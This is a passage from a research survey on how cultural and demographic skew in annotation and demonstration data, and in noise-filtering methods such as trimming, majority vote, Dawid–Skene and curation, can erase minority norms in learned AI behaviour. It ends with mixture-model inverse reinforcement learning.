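These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, also says that systems trained mainly on English default to Anglophone directness. It relies on the taarof results and earlier work by Havaldar, so it adds no independent evidence.

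More recent models still behave differently when the language changes. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 items from American classified ads, in English and in Korean. Sellers softened their face-threatening moves 11.7 percent of the time in Korean and 3.6 percent in English. They also conceded more in Korean, and 77.3 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 52.5 percent in English. With Qwen3.7 Flash, the gap in deal rates was smaller, at 13.9 percentage points, and its confidence interval reached zero.

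The effect may not come from Korean norms. Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions as well as the conversation, and an instruction to be headstrong may sound milder in Korean. The figures on softening also rely on another language model's labels, which nobody formally validated. *LoCar* (2026) gives reason for caution about such labels, because it found that language models often confused two neighboring levels of Korean formality. Agreement with human judgments rose from 0.69 to 0.94 once a simple program checked the verb endings.

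Prompts can also describe the recipient. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five American workplace emails into Japanese. One prompt only requested a translation, another stated that the recipient was Japanese, and a third explained Japanese business norms. They concluded from an analysis of the wording and ratings by 50 native speakers that culturally tailored prompts can improve cultural fit. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar et al. (2025) report that without such help, language models tend to pull translations toward a neutral style and do worse in non-Western languages.

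Even in English, "Western directness" describes only some of what these models do. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared feedback written by people with feedback from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The models used more negative politeness, such as hedging, than people did, even in situations where people built rapport. But *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that when models refuse a request, they do so explicitly 90 percent of the time and never hedge. How direct a model is by default seems to depend on the task as well as on the culture behind its training data.

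Language is also only a rough guide to etiquette. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites research showing that age affects how directly Germans make requests, and that British and Australian students word emails to faculty differently. A prompt's being in Spanish doesn't show whether the user is in Madrid or Mexico City, though a model might learn the user's etiquette during the conversation.

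### Ratings and actual conversation

People who rate text can detect large differences in tone. POPQUORN's labelers reliably noticed when someone had rewritten an email to be more polite. Thanks and apologies count as polite in all four languages that Havaldar and colleagues studied.

Individual judgments are much less consistent. Agreement among the Wikipedia labelers averaged 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure is strict, since it treats "polite" and "slightly polite" as a complete disagreement, but a label based on three ratings is still very noisy. Havaldar and colleagues also warn that text rated in isolation loses part of what makes it polite. "Bro" can insult a stranger and show affection to a friend, and a labeler who sees only the message has to guess which is meant. *PragAlign* (2026), a system that helps people write replies in Chinese and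 Japanese, addresses this by asking about the relationship, the audience or the urgency when the answer would change the reply.

A response can score as polite and still break a cultural norm. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's responses involving taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met Persian expectations. Warmly thanking a driver for a free ride sounds polite to anyone who doesn't know that the offer is a ritual. Taarof also takes several turns of offering and refusing, while the benchmark scores a single response.

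People may also prefer a style they wouldn't use themselves. In Zhao and Hawkins's study, evaluators chose the models' feedback over human feedback in 66 percent of trials, even though it contained more hedging. The feedback was meant for a fictional character, so their choices don't show how people would feel about receiving it on their own work. Tenzer and colleagues came a little closer to measuring consequences by asking labelers how likely they would be to comply with each request, but the answers are still only stated intentions. A stronger test would send different versions of a message to real recipients and record whether they agreed, took offense or stopped replying.

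## Whose behavior is in the data, and how does the skew reach the learned constraints?

Training data rarely represents every group equally. The imbalance comes from ordinary decisions, such as where to send a recording car, where to hire labelers and which recordings to discard. How much the skew matters depends on the training objective and on who supplies the examples of each situation.

### From the street to the dataset

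The skew starts with where people record driving data. Of the 191 driving datasets in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), 40 come from the United States, and western Europe and East Asia also have large shares. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) covers 78 street-scene datasets, 59 of which name their countries. Those 59 cover an average of 1.8 countries each, and 14 include Germany. Rural roads are also rare. These counts ignore dataset size, so they don't measure shares of driving time. But the most widely used benchmarks have the same bias, coming mainly from a handful of American and European cities and Singapore, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

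Within a city, the data depends on who drives and where they go. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (2025) used interviews to study how Amsterdam collects its street-view images, and found that official policies, the city's layout and the drivers' emotional state influenced the collection. A driver's mood probably matters more when the data records the driving itself.

Labelers come through hiring platforms, which have their own skews. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and score the answers. Outside the US and Britain, the platform's workers were mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers used 33 national studies to set quotas. Their sample still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

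*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, and compared it with PRISM and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Labelers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
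| Countries with a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US, UK (473 people) | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India (2,215 people) |

Anthropic's labelers made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's taste could affect a lot of the data.

Researchers then decide what to keep. According to the traffic survey, driving datasets consist overwhelmingly of ordinary driving, with few near-misses or conflicts between human drivers and automated cars. Drivers have to settle who gives way in those situations, so the datasets have the fewest examples of the situations where norms matter most.

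A balanced recruitment plan doesn't guarantee balanced data. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe. They had aimed for equal numbers in each age and ethnic group, but 56 of the labelers belonged to Generation Z and only 31 to Generation X or older. They then removed 19 labelers for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast. Those removed included 6 of the 29 Black labelers and none of the 22 Latine ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

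The people who write the instructions also shape the result. For the DICES dataset, safety experts, who write the guidelines for such work, labeled the same 350 conversations as the ordinary labelers. The experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary labelers on 34 percent of the conversations, including 30 percent that the experts considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. A company that trains on the experts' labels would therefore get a much stricter chatbot than one that trains on the ordinary labelers'.

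### How much influence a small group has

Training on pooled data minimizes a total loss, which is the sum of each group's average loss *L* weighted by its share *w* of the data:

$$L(x)=\sum_g w_g\,L_g(x)$$

With squared error and one shared prediction, the best value for two groups with averages μ_A and μ_B is

$$x^*=\mu_A+w_B(\mu_B-\mu_A)$$

A group with 5 percent of the data therefore moves the prediction by 5 percent of the gap between the groups. In the single-file walking experiments, German walkers stopped about 36 centimeters behind the person ahead, and Indian walkers about 22. A robot trained to queue on data that was 95 percent German and 5 percent Indian would leave 35.3 centimeters, 7 millimeters less than if all the data were German.

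Hard constraints work differently, because a single violation rules out a prohibition. Suppose every walker kept exactly their group's distance and a learner inferred the closest permitted gap. With only German recordings, the limit would be 36 centimeters. One Indian recording would lower it to 22, however small the Indian share of the data. If the engineer drew just 20 recordings at random from the same 95/5 mix, there would be a 36 percent chance that none were Indian, so the robot's constraint would depend on the draw. With 100 recordings, that chance falls below 1 percent.

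A soft constraint would instead shift in proportion to each group's share, as the squared-error prediction does.

### When a small group sets the norm

A group with a small share of the whole dataset may still supply most of the examples of one situation. Suppose a dataset has 950 clips from an American city, including 10 of roundabouts, and 50 clips from a European town, including 40 of roundabouts. The European drivers supply 5 percent of the data but 80 percent of the roundabout clips. If the model can distinguish roundabouts from other roads, its squared-error prediction there will be 80 percent of the way from the American drivers' average behavior to the European drivers', and it will drive that way at American roundabouts too.

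In general, if a fraction *p* of each group's data shows the situation, group B's share of the examples is

$$w_{B\mid s}=\frac{w_B\,p_B}{w_A\,p_A+w_B\,p_B}$$

Skew also arises when people choose what to talk about. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones. A reward model trained on these conversations would learn disproportionately from Americans how to discuss abortion, even if the sample as a whole were balanced.

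Skew can also enter the data by accident. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analyzed social media comments that people had rated for hatefulness. The comments with the most slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters happened to have more Hindu labelers, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A model trained on this data could learn that unusual spelling makes a comment harmless, when the pattern came from how comments were assigned to labelers.

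### How much do labelers' backgrounds matter?

In one DICES conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when they got back. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70 percent of the 23 Black labelers called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 white labelers. The researchers picked this example to illustrate disagreement, and among 350 conversations rated by groups this small, a handful would show a gap that wide by chance. But the history of lynching in the US is a good reason to think this gap is real.

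Across all conversations, race alone made no clear difference to the ratings, though some combinations of race and gender did. Age had a stronger effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of that effect. The text says older labelers gave fewer "safe" ratings, while a figure caption says they gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

Homan and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in ratings their models explained. A model given only the identity of the labeler and the conversation explained 58.8 percent. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4 percent. The first model already gave each labeler a personal level of strictness, which includes whatever they share with their group, so the small increase doesn't mean that demographics hardly matter. On their own, the added variables explained 28.1 percent. That figure includes the phase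 of data collection, which had the largest effect, and the last phase used different conversations. Demographics therefore explain less than 28.1 percent, but these figures don't show how much less.

Newer work suggests that some earlier studies overstated the evidence for demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed POPQUORN's ratings of how offensive online comments were. They found many significant effects of race and age when they ignored differences between individual labelers, but none of these stayed significant once the model accounted for how strict each labeler was. The estimates hardly changed. For example, the estimated effect for Black labelers went from 0.18 to 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The difference may be real, but a few hundred labelers are too few to establish it.

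Standard errors of that size imply that labelers' personal strictness has a standard deviation of roughly half a point on the five-point scale. Two people from the same group would then typically differ by about half a point, much more than the 0.19 estimated for the group, so a labeler's race would be a poor guide to their ratings.

Labelers' backgrounds seem to affect how they rate particular kinds of text more than how strict they are overall. In the same ratings, hateful words raised older labelers' scores more than younger ones'. In the hate-speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Averages by age or ideology alone would hide this. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) models people's preferences between chatbots as a baseline plus separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics.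 It also checks for effects of combinations of these traits, because separate effects can't represent a reversal like this one.

Even these patterns may depend on which people a researcher hires. Maurer and colleagues split the labelers of a large international dataset into two random halves with similar demographics, and only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. Their method deliberately discards small and uncertain effects, so some of the effects that appeared in only one half may have been real but too weak to detect in the other.

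PRISM shows how such differences can affect a choice between models. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 participants produced quite different rankings.

### When labelers choose between similar answers

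Labelers can express a preference only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. A religious person who wants a chatbot to mention faith when someone is grieving can't teach it to do so by choosing among four secular replies.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often a model's answers reflect different values, using two contrasts from the World Values Survey. One sets traditional and religious values against secular ones, and the other sets security ("survival" values) against self-expression. When they drew four answers independently from a model, the set included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 percent. When they instead asked a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

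They then trained models on PRISM's prompts, replacing human labelers with GPT-4o, which always picked the answer closer to one chosen value, as if everyone in the data shared it. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones about half the time, close to chance. With the deliberately varied answers, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the win rates measure whether training moved a model toward GPT-4o's idea of a value, which may differ from what people holding that value would want.

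The experiment shows that recruitment alone can't always fix the data. The simulated labelers for each value in effect had 100 percent of the votes, but the model still learned little from them when the answers were too similar.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and concluded that 21 models' English answers covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. This figure probably overstates the mismatch. Participants chose from answers written to represent opposing values, plus an ordinary answer from Llama, and the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the Llama answer.

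### Do demonstrators' backgrounds change a learned constraint?

The studies of labelers examined judgments of text, so they don't show that a robot would learn a different constraint from different demonstrators. Labelers can object to behavior that nobody in the data performed, while a demonstration shows only what one person did with a particular goal in a particular place. A labeler who thinks it's rude to pass close to someone may still squeeze past people in a crowded station.

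*From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) argues that robots that imitate how people walk can reproduce discrimination and segregation. If pedestrians give some people less room than others, a robot that copies them could do the same. The paper proposes that robots should monitor their own behavior for bias and update after deployment. The argument is plausible, but it rests on example scenarios and similar failures in other kinds of AI, such as face recognition, not on a comparison of robots trained by different groups.

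The driving studies come closer to showing how skewed data affects learned constraints. On Singapore's roads, a policy cloned from Singapore drivers did better than one cloned from Boston drivers, so the source of the demonstrations changed what the model learned. But the two groups also drove on different roads, so the gap may not come from differences in how they drive. Behavior cloning also doesn't infer constraints.

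In a direct test, two groups would steer the same robot through the same corridors with the same goals, and researchers would infer constraints from each group separately. They would also need to split each group at random and compare the constraints inferred from each half. If the halves differed as much as the two groups did, the difference between the groups could come from individual habits.

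### Reweighting, recruitment and worst-group training

Reweighting gives each example from a small group more influence during training. In the queueing example, giving German and Indian walkers equal total weight changes the robot's gap from 35.3 to 29 centimeters. This treats the groups more equally, but neither group leaves a 29-centimeter gap. Under squared error, the shared prediction is always a weighted average of the groups' norms, so it matches one group's norm exactly only if the other group's weight is zero.

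Equal weights can make the robot worse at choosing a passing side. In the earlier example, it aimed 20 centimeters left of the person's midline with a 70/30 split, but with equal weights it aims straight at the person.

Reweighting also makes the result less reliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recordings come from the smaller group. For both groups to have equal weight, each of those 50 has to count 19 times as much as a recording from the larger group. If recordings vary equally within both groups, the weighted average is only as precise as an ordinary average of 190 recordings. If the 50 recordings come from five people, their personal habits get the extra weight too.

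Reweighting the data does nothing for hard constraints, since a violation with a small weight still makes the probability of the data zero. It also can't help a group that is missing from the data.

Stratified recruitment, which sets a quota for each group, can bring in missing groups. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of recruitment by repeatedly drawing small groups from PRISM's US and British samples, letting each group choose its favorite model, and measuring how well everyone else liked that model. Larger representative groups mostly chose better than smaller ones, and groups drawn from only one part of the population tended to choose models that people outside it liked less. However, groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of 100, while leaving nonwhite people worse off. A company that measured only average satisfaction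 would therefore see the less diverse group as an improvement.

Setting quotas also means choosing between representing the population and representing groups equally. Suppose the pool for the lynching conversation contained only Black and white labelers who answered at the rates above. If one in eight were Black, about 40 percent of the pool would call the reply unsafe. If half were Black, 53 percent would. Both pools are defensible, but a majority would call the reply unsafe only in the second.

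Maurer and colleagues suggest recruiting more people from a group specifically for the items where its views are likely to differ. For example, many women of different backgrounds should rate comments containing slurs aimed at women. This approach requires researchers to know in advance which items will divide opinion between groups.

Worst-group training replaces the weighted sum with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

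$$\min_x\ \max_g\ L_g(x)$$

Group size no longer matters, which protects minorities from being outvoted. With squared error and two groups that vary equally, the answer is the midpoint between their averages. The table shows what each approach does in the two running examples.

| Training method | Queueing gap (95% German, 5% Indian) | Passing (70% left, 30% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 35.3 cm | 20 cm left of the midline, collides |
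| Equal group weights | 29 cm | Straight at the person |
| Worst-group training | 29 cm | Straight at the person |
| Hard constraint, any positive weights | At least 22 cm | Forbids neither side |

Worst-group training favors a group whose behavior is more varied, because that group's loss is harder to reduce. Suppose the gaps had a standard deviation of 10 centimeters in the Indian data and 5 centimeters in the German data. The robot would then leave about 26 centimeters instead of 29, even though neither group's average had changed. Careless recording could have the same effect, because it also makes a group's data more varied.

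Worst-group training works better when there is an option that both groups accept. In the example of three draft emails, both groups found the plain draft fairly good, but a model trained on average ratings chose it only if each group supplied at least 40 percent of the ratings. A model trained to maximize the lower of the two groups' ratings would choose it regardless of how many ratings each group supplied. A robot that must pass on the same side in both the keep-left and the keep-right city has no such option.

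## When does filtering out noise remove a minority's convention?

Engineers usually clean their data before training because some of it is wrong. A person steering a robot arm drops the object, a driver drifts out of the lane, or a labeler clicks through the questions without reading them. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the standard behavior cloning loss trains a robot to imitate incorrect examples instead of what the person meant to do.

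A filter has to identify mistakes without information about what people intended, so most filters flag records that differ from the rest. But people who follow a different convention also produce such records.

### Trimming the extremes

A trimmed mean sorts the values, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. Suppose 92 percent of demonstrators pass 50 centimeters to the right of an oncoming person, and the other 8 percent, all from one town where people keep left, pass 50 centimeters to the left. Dropping 10 percent from each end removes everyone who passes on the left, and the average moves from 42 centimeters right of the person to 50.

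If the robot must follow one rule everywhere, filtering out the keep-left recordings helps the majority and does little harm to the keep-left town, where a robot passing 42 centimeters to the right was already on the wrong side. The greater harm comes later, when an engineer wants to give each town its own rule but no longer has any recordings of the keep-left one.

A larger minority survives in part. If a share *m* of the data sits at one end and the engineer trims a smaller share *t* from each end, the minority's new share is

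$$\frac{m-t}{1-2t}$$

Trimming 10 percent of the data from each end shrinks a minority at one end from 12 percent of the data to 2.5 percent, or from 30 percent to 25 percent. Absolute-error training, which returns the median, is the limiting case of trimming almost half the data from each end.

Trimming removes extreme behavior, whether or not it is wrong. It keeps data from a driver who texts while driving at an average speed, and from a minority whose preferred distance falls between those of two larger groups.

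*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses a median of means, which protects against a fixed fraction of arbitrary outliers. The general technique splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. Its effect on a minority depends on the size of the blocks. With blocks of 100, nearly every block contains some of the 8 percent who pass on the left, so they keep about their original influence. With blocks of five, 66 percent of blocks contain no left-passers, so they don't affect the median. The method resists outliers only when most blocks are free of them, so a block size small enough to protect against errors also removes a minority that makes up the same share of the data as the errors.

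### Outliers in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model across many devices. Each device trains on its own recordings and sends a server only the resulting change to the model. The server normally averages these changes, but a faulty or hacked device can send anything, so some servers instead use a trimmed mean or another outlier-resistant rule.

Attacks can make a model much worse at detecting rare cases. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a model trained with plain averaging scored 0.72 on this task without an attack and 0.03 under one, using a measure (F1) that runs from 0 to 1. With an outlier-resistant rule, the model scored 0.39 under attack.

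A device usually collects its data in one place, so a local convention affects only the updates from a few devices, which then differ from the rest. Suppose 8 of 100 delivery robots work in the keep-left town and the server discards the ten highest and ten lowest values for each number in the model. If a single number controlled the passing side, the server would discard what all eight robots had learned about it. In a real network, many numbers affect that choice, and the eight robots' values wouldn't be extreme for all of them, so some of their influence might survive. The server has no access to the recordings, so it can't use them to check whether the robots are faulty or just working in a different place.

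Federated learning researchers know about this problem. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) notes that outlier-resistant methods assume all devices have statistically similar data, which conflicts with how people use federated learning. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) acknowledges that filtering outliers "may inadvertently discard minority perspectives" and describes a trade-off between inclusivity and robustness.

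### Weighting demonstrators by expertise

Another approach keeps all the data but gives less weight to demonstrators who seem unskilled. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each person's expertise while learning the policy. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, they model demonstrator *i* as

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

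Here π* is the single best policy, |*A*| is the number of actions, and ρ is the person's expertise in state *s*. A person with expertise 1 follows the best policy, and one with expertise 0 acts at random.

Suppose 80 percent of demonstrators always pass on the right and 20 percent always pass on the left. Behavior cloning would learn to go right 80 percent of the time. Under this formula, the data is most probable if the best policy always goes right and the left-passers have an expertise of 0, as if they chose sides by coin toss. A coin toss would produce ten left passes in a row only about once in 1,000 tries, but the formula has no better way to describe a skilled person who follows a different rule. The formula would give the same result with a 51/49 split.

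Because expertise can vary by state, the left-passers could keep their influence in an empty corridor and lose it only where the convention matters.

The method works well on the problems Beliaev and colleagues designed it for. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including chess endgames, where weak players really do make worse moves.

Other methods make a similar assumption about the majority. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that more than half the data comes from the expert policy. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that gives more weight to the most common behavior, on the assumption that it is clean and optimal. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) instead adjusts the weights using a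 separate measure of the policy's performance. This could protect a minority's convention, but only if the measure includes performance among people who share that convention.

### Majority vote

Datasets of judgments often have several labels per item, and researchers commonly keep the most popular one. Suppose five labelers come at random from a population that is 80 percent group A and 20 percent group B, and the two groups disagree about an item. Group A's answer wins if at least three of the five labelers belong to it:

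$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+5(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5\approx 0.94$$

Hiring more labelers makes group B's position worse. With 15 per item, group A wins 99.6 percent of the time.

With five labelers, group B still wins 6 percent of these items, but only because of which labelers happened to be chosen. Similar messages would therefore have opposite labels in a model's training data. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, warn about this inconsistency and propose a model that predicts each labeler's answer with a separate output but shares most of its network across labelers.

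Researchers trained a model to predict each person's labels on 27,665 social media posts, which 18 people had labeled for hate speech. A majority vote of the model's predictions scored 59.5 out of 100 at predicting the real majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Results on six emotions were mixed. The model trained on individual labels did better on two, or on four after the researchers excluded labelers with little data. Keeping dissenters' answers can therefore help even when the goal is to predict the majority, though these scores don't measure how well the model predicts a minority's views.

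Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tested that more directly. Their model predicts which group an offensive comment targets, then uses labelers' demographics and survey answers to predict how labelers from that group would rate it. Its average error in predicting a targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. It also better predicted how much members of the targeted group disagreed with one another.

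### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for weighting labelers by their accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the answers, often the majority vote. It estimates each labeler's accuracy from how often they match those answers, then re-estimates the answers with more weight on the more accurate labelers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. In a simple version with two possible answers, a labeler with accuracy *p* gets a voting weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

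Suppose ten people label 100 messages as polite or rude. Seven belong to group A, which considers 80 of the messages polite, and each of the seven makes five careless errors. Two belong to group B, make no errors, and sincerely disagree with group A about 30 messages. The tenth clicks "polite" every time without reading.

| Labeler | Estimated accuracy | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Member of group A, five errors | 95% | 2.94 |
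| Person who always clicks "polite" | 80% | 1.39 |
| Member of group B, no errors | 70% | 0.85 |

An engineer who removes everyone below 75 percent would lose both members of group B but keep the person who never reads the messages. If the groups disagreed about 60 messages instead of 30, group B's weight would be −0.41, and a group B member's vote for "polite" would count as evidence that the message is rude.

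The full Dawid–Skene model has separate error rates for polite and rude messages. It would detect that the tenth person's answers contain no information, but it would still count group B's disagreements as errors.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 labelers, split 80/20 between two groups, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed more often, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and a related model called MACE became worse at recovering the smaller group's answers. This was inevitable because each method allows only one true answer per item. The disagreement also distorted the scores for individual labelers. MACE's estimates of labelers' competence correlated at 0.58 with their true competence, compared with 0.81 for the NUTMEG model, which allows a different true answer for each group.

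NUTMEG requires data on which group each labeler belongs to and enough labels from the smaller group. When the groups disagreed on a fifth of the items, it recovered a 30 percent minority's answers with 92 percent accuracy from five labels per item. Copying the majority's answers would have scored about 80 percent. For a 10 percent minority, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy.

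### What filters remove in practice

To test a filter properly, researchers need to know who the bad labelers were, but most datasets discard that information. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found two datasets that kept it. DICES, the chatbot-safety dataset, includes 19 rejected labelers, and a survey of 207 crowd workers includes 40 who had failed quality checks. The researchers ranked people by three reliability scores and removed the lowest scorers first.

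On DICES, two of the scores worked best when used to remove only 2 to 4 percent of labelers. Removing more eventually pulled the average rating away from that of the honest labelers. On the survey, none of the scores separated spammers from honest workers any better than removing nobody.

Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out were unusually repetitive, like someone who always clicks "polite." The filters often removed honest people with unusual opinions. The study measured how much variety the answers lost, but didn't identify whose opinions disappeared, so it doesn't show that the filters removed any particular group.

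According to Fleisig and colleagues, Pei and Jurgens used a cutoff on MACE's competence score when they built POPQUORN, the politeness dataset. If that cutoff removed people who consistently disagreed with the majority, the group differences in POPQUORN may be smaller than the real ones.

Robotics researchers call filtering demonstrations "curation." Chen, Lessing and colleagues (*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, 2025) trained a robot on all the demonstrations, let it try the task, and then removed the demonstrations that resembled its failed attempts. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, the method removed between 16 and 67 percent of the demonstrations, depending on the mix, and raised the average success rate from 79.9 to 94.4 percent. On real robots, it tended to remove demonstrations of picking up a strawberry from above and of grasping a marker by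 the edge of its cap.

Those demonstrators had all completed the task. Chen and colleagues explain that a robot may fail with a strategy because the strategy is unreliable or because the data has too few examples of it. In the second case, curation would make a rare strategy even rarer. These experiments involved ways of grasping objects, but a passing convention could disappear in the same way. A robot tested only in a keep-right city would fail whenever it copied a left-passer, so the filter would remove the left-passer's demonstrations. Chen and colleagues recommend their method for the final stage of training, not for earlier stages, where variety may help.

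Some quality scores don't improve the robot. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that intuitive measures of quality sometimes did worse than choosing demonstrations at random. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) compared seven scores, and the one that best detected defective demonstrations produced the worst policy. When good and bad demonstrations differed in length, five of the seven also looked more accurate than they were. A score that depends on length could penalize a courteous custom that takes time, such as the Pittsburgh left.

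### The case for filtering

Keeping every pattern in the data would also keep the reckless ones. If the recorded drivers ran 1 percent of red lights, a policy that reproduced the whole distribution of their behavior would run 1 percent too. A taxi with that policy that met 100 red lights a day would run about one of them.

Hard-constraint inference needs filtering most of all, because a single violation in the data makes the learner drop a prohibition. Filtering out rare violations can restore a prohibition that most people respect, but not one that only a minority respects, because the majority often violates it and the filter treats common behavior as normal.

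Combining labels also has benefits. When Ivey and colleagues tested their method, NUTMEG, on POPQUORN's politeness ratings, even simple majority voting often reduced noise, and NUTMEG did better. On the offensiveness ratings, no method had a significant advantage, which fits Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis, which found no clear group differences in those ratings.

For questions with a clear answer, such as whether a photograph shows a stop sign, someone who disagrees with nearly everyone else probably wasn't paying attention. But for questions where groups have different norms, filtering out people who disagree can remove a minority's convention. Engineers can filter on other evidence for those questions. Fleisig and colleagues (2025) suggest using the time people spend on each item and their answers to test questions with known answers. For driving, crash reports and sensor faults could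 serve the same purpose. Engineers can also set aside unusual recordings instead of deleting them, then check them for a second norm using a mixture model or a method like the clustering of labelers in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026).

### Telling a convention from an error

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recordings of people passing each other, 100 from each of ten towns, and in 80 of them people pass on the left. The engineer has to decide whether those 80 are mistakes.

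One test is whether the left passes cluster by place or group. If mistakes were equally common everywhere, each town would have about eight left passes, and even 20 in one town would be hard to explain by chance. But a cluster can also come from a construction site on the right-hand side of the street or a camera that mirrors its images. The test also requires data on the right grouping, which engineers often don't have. In the 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, adding only a labeler's race to the text didn't improve predictions of individual ratings, but adding demographics and survey answers together reduced the error by 22 percent. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that race and gender affected labels in its toxicity and hate-speech data, but it also distinguishes disagreement that researchers can attribute to such groups from disagreement they can't.

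Consistency within a group is another sign of a convention. If nine out of ten people in one town pass on the left, they probably share one. But a group can share a mistake, such as a bad habit that every robot operator learned from the same instructor. Members of a group can also disagree about a real norm. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing a community with outsiders misses the range of views inside the community.

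An engineer can also check whether the same person repeats the behavior in similar situations. A person is unlikely to make the same slip three times in a row, but a driver who always tailgates is as consistent as one who follows a local custom. The most repetitive labelers in DICES were often spammers.

Other people's reactions can show whether they expected the behavior. A driver who knows the Pittsburgh left will wait for the turning car, while a driver elsewhere may brake hard or honk. But people also make way for reckless drivers to avoid being hit, and a visitor may react badly to a normal local custom. Sometimes the person at risk, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck, can't react at all.

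A dangerous custom can pass all four tests. If everyone in a town speeds past its school, the speeding will be local, shared and repeated, and other drivers will expect it.

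## Can a learner discover several norms in unlabeled demonstrations?

An engineer can look for a second norm in unusual recordings even if nobody noted which group each demonstrator came from. A mixture model estimates several hidden types of demonstrator from the data, and each type can have its own rule.

### Guessing types and rewards in turn

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) combined this idea with inverse reinforcement learning. Neither the type of each trajectory nor the reward for each type is given, so the algorithm starts with random guesses. It then alternates between using the current rewards to estimate which type each trajectory probably came from and using those estimates to refit each type's reward. This is expectation–maximization, a general method for data with missing labels.

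The expectation step computes the probability *z* that trajectory τ*ᵢ* came from type *k*:

$$z_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\,P(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)}{\sum_j \rho_j\,P(\tau_i\mid\theta_j)}$$

Here θ*ₖ* is the type's reward, ρ*ₖ* is its estimated share of the trajectories, and *P* is the probability that someone with that reward would take the recorded actions. The maximization step then updates the shares and the rewards, with each trajectory counting toward a type in proportion to *z*:

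$$\rho_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{ik},\qquad \theta_k=\arg\max_\theta \sum_i z_{ik}\log P(\tau_i\mid\theta)$$

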